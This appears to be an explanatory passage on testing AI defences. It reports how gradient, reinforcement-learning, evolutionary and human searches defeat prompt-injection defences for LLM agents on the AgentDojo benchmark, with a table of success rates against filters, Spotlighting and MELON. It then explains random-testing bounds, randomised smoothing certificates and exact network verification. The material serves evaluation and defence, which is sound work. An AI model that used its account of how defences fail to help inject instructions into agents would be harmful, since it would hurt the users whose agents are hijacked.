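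The researchers chose from four kinds of search for each defence.

- The gradient search was GCG. They used it on only one defence because they consider such methods unreliable for text.
- In reinforcement learning, a language model proposed an attack, saw the response and its score, and had five tries per session. Training on many sessions then improved the model.
- The evolutionary search kept a varied collection of earlier attempts. A language model rewrote some of them, and another rated the results from 1 to 10, because a plain success or failure gives the search nothing to climb.
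- The human search was an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

Some defences only add instructions to the prompt. The evolutionary search beat two of these, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, in more than 95% of scenarios in the main results. A third, RPO, failed in 96% of cases against GCG and 98% against reinforcement learning. Other defences train the model on known attacks. One of these, MetaSecAlign, had a reported attack success rate of 2%, but the evolutionary search reached 96%. Reinforcement learning succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ.

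The table shows results for defences the researchers tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent encounters injected text while carrying out office tasks. The fixed attack is a template supplied with the benchmark. The search could use up to 800 queries per scenario, and the medians include only the scenarios where it succeeded.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | Median queries | GPT-5 Mini: search | Median queries |
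|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% | 38 |
| Protect AI filter | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 81 |
| PIGuard filter | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 |
| PromptGuard filter | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor filter | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 76 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% | 110 |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, but the search succeeded in 75% of the undefended scenarios. A developer who relied on the fixed attack would have concluded that this model needed no protection.

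Nasr and colleagues conclude that the defences based on instructions made no difference. The Gemini results are consistent with this, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. Part of this drop may be chance, since they report high variation between runs. PIGuard was the most effective defence on Gemini, but with it the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

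The search succeeded more often against MELON, a defence that runs the model a second time to check for injected instructions, when the model rewriting the attacks had exact details of how MELON works. On Llama-3.3-70B, the success rate was 76% without any information about the defence and 95% with those details.

People did better than the automated search. In the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 20 (69%). At least one participant succeeded in each scenario, including the nine where the search found nothing after 800 queries.

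The comparison somewhat favours the people, because many of them tried each scenario and the search had only one run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Success rates per submission were low, often a few percent, and on five of six models they were higher with the PromptGuard filter than without it. A filter can't make a model easier to attack, so such rates must depend heavily on who was trying and how hard they tried.

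Nasr and colleagues left out one group of defences, in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted text. Injected text can't add a step to a plan that already exists, so the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. This protection comes from how the system works, which makes it stronger evidence than an unsuccessful search. But these defences make the agent noticeably less useful and suit only some tasks. They can't be used, for example, when the agent has to read an email before deciding what to do next.

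### What random tests can rule out

Random tests allow a more definite conclusion than an unsuccessful search, though about a different question. If a target fails with probability p on each independent input, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. If n random tests produce no failures, a developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below

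3/n

A thousand tests without a failure give an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, and lowering that bound to one in a million takes 3 million tests without a failure. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 150 million kilometres, an automated car would have to drive 450 million kilometres without one to show that it is at least as safe. Lambertenghi and colleagues also give a distance of hundreds of millions of kilometres, and note that a change to the software can require new evidence. Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs needed, but only in a simulation and with a suitable sampling distribution.

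The bound also assumes that the judge detects every failure. If it detects only a fraction r of them (its recall), the bound becomes 3/(r·n). With Qwen2.5-7B's recall of 17.4%, a thousand tests without a reported failure would give a bound of 1.7% instead of 0.3%.

Most importantly, the bound holds only for inputs drawn the same way as those in actual use, so it doesn't cover inputs that an adversary chooses. In the earlier calculation for a linear target with 150,528 input values, random search needed about 3,000 queries to find a failure, while any realistic number of random tests would have found none. The bound also doesn't apply to the queries of a search, because each query depends on the results of earlier ones.

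### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that no input in a stated allowed set can change the target's answer, so it also covers search methods that nobody has invented yet. Randomised smoothing, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published it in 2019, can certify almost any image classifier.

1. The method adds random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and asks the classifier for a label.
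2. It repeats this many times and returns the most common label as its answer.
3. From the counts, it calculates a share p that this label's true share exceeds with high confidence, for instance 99.9%.
4. If p is above one half, no change to the image with an ℓ2 length below σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the most common label.

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a fraction p of a standard normal distribution lies. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so noise with σ = 0.25 gives a certified distance of 0.32. With the same noise, a certified distance of 0.5 requires p = 0.977.

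The proof works because a small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new distributions overlap so much that the label's share of the copies can fall by only a limited amount, however the classifier labels each copy. Step 3 uses the same statistics as the 3/n bound, but here the result holds against an adversary because the defender draws the noise after the adversary has chosen the image.

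Certification is slow. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which would take about 17 minutes at 100 queries per second. The certified distance grows slowly with the number of copies. If every copy gets the same label, 1,000 copies certify a distance of about 2.5σ and 100,000 copies about 3.8σ. Adding more noise (a larger σ) extends the distance but makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier got 67% of unaltered images right and could certify a correct label at a distance of 0.5 for 49%. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues raised that 49% to 71% by removing the noise with a diffusion model before classifying each copy.

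A distance of 0.5 is small. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, it changes each by 0.0013, about a third of one brightness level in an ordinary digital image. Turning one colour channel of one pixel from fully off to fully on moves the picture a distance of 1, which is too far. The Square Attack's tests with this norm allowed a distance of 5.

For small networks, a program can check a whole range of inputs exactly instead of relying on samples. In 2017 Katz and colleagues used a program called Reluplex to check experimental networks from the ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems. Each network had five inputs and 300 artificial neurons. Reluplex proved several safety rules for every input in a given range and found an input that broke another rule. The time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so exact checks are impractical for large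 language models.
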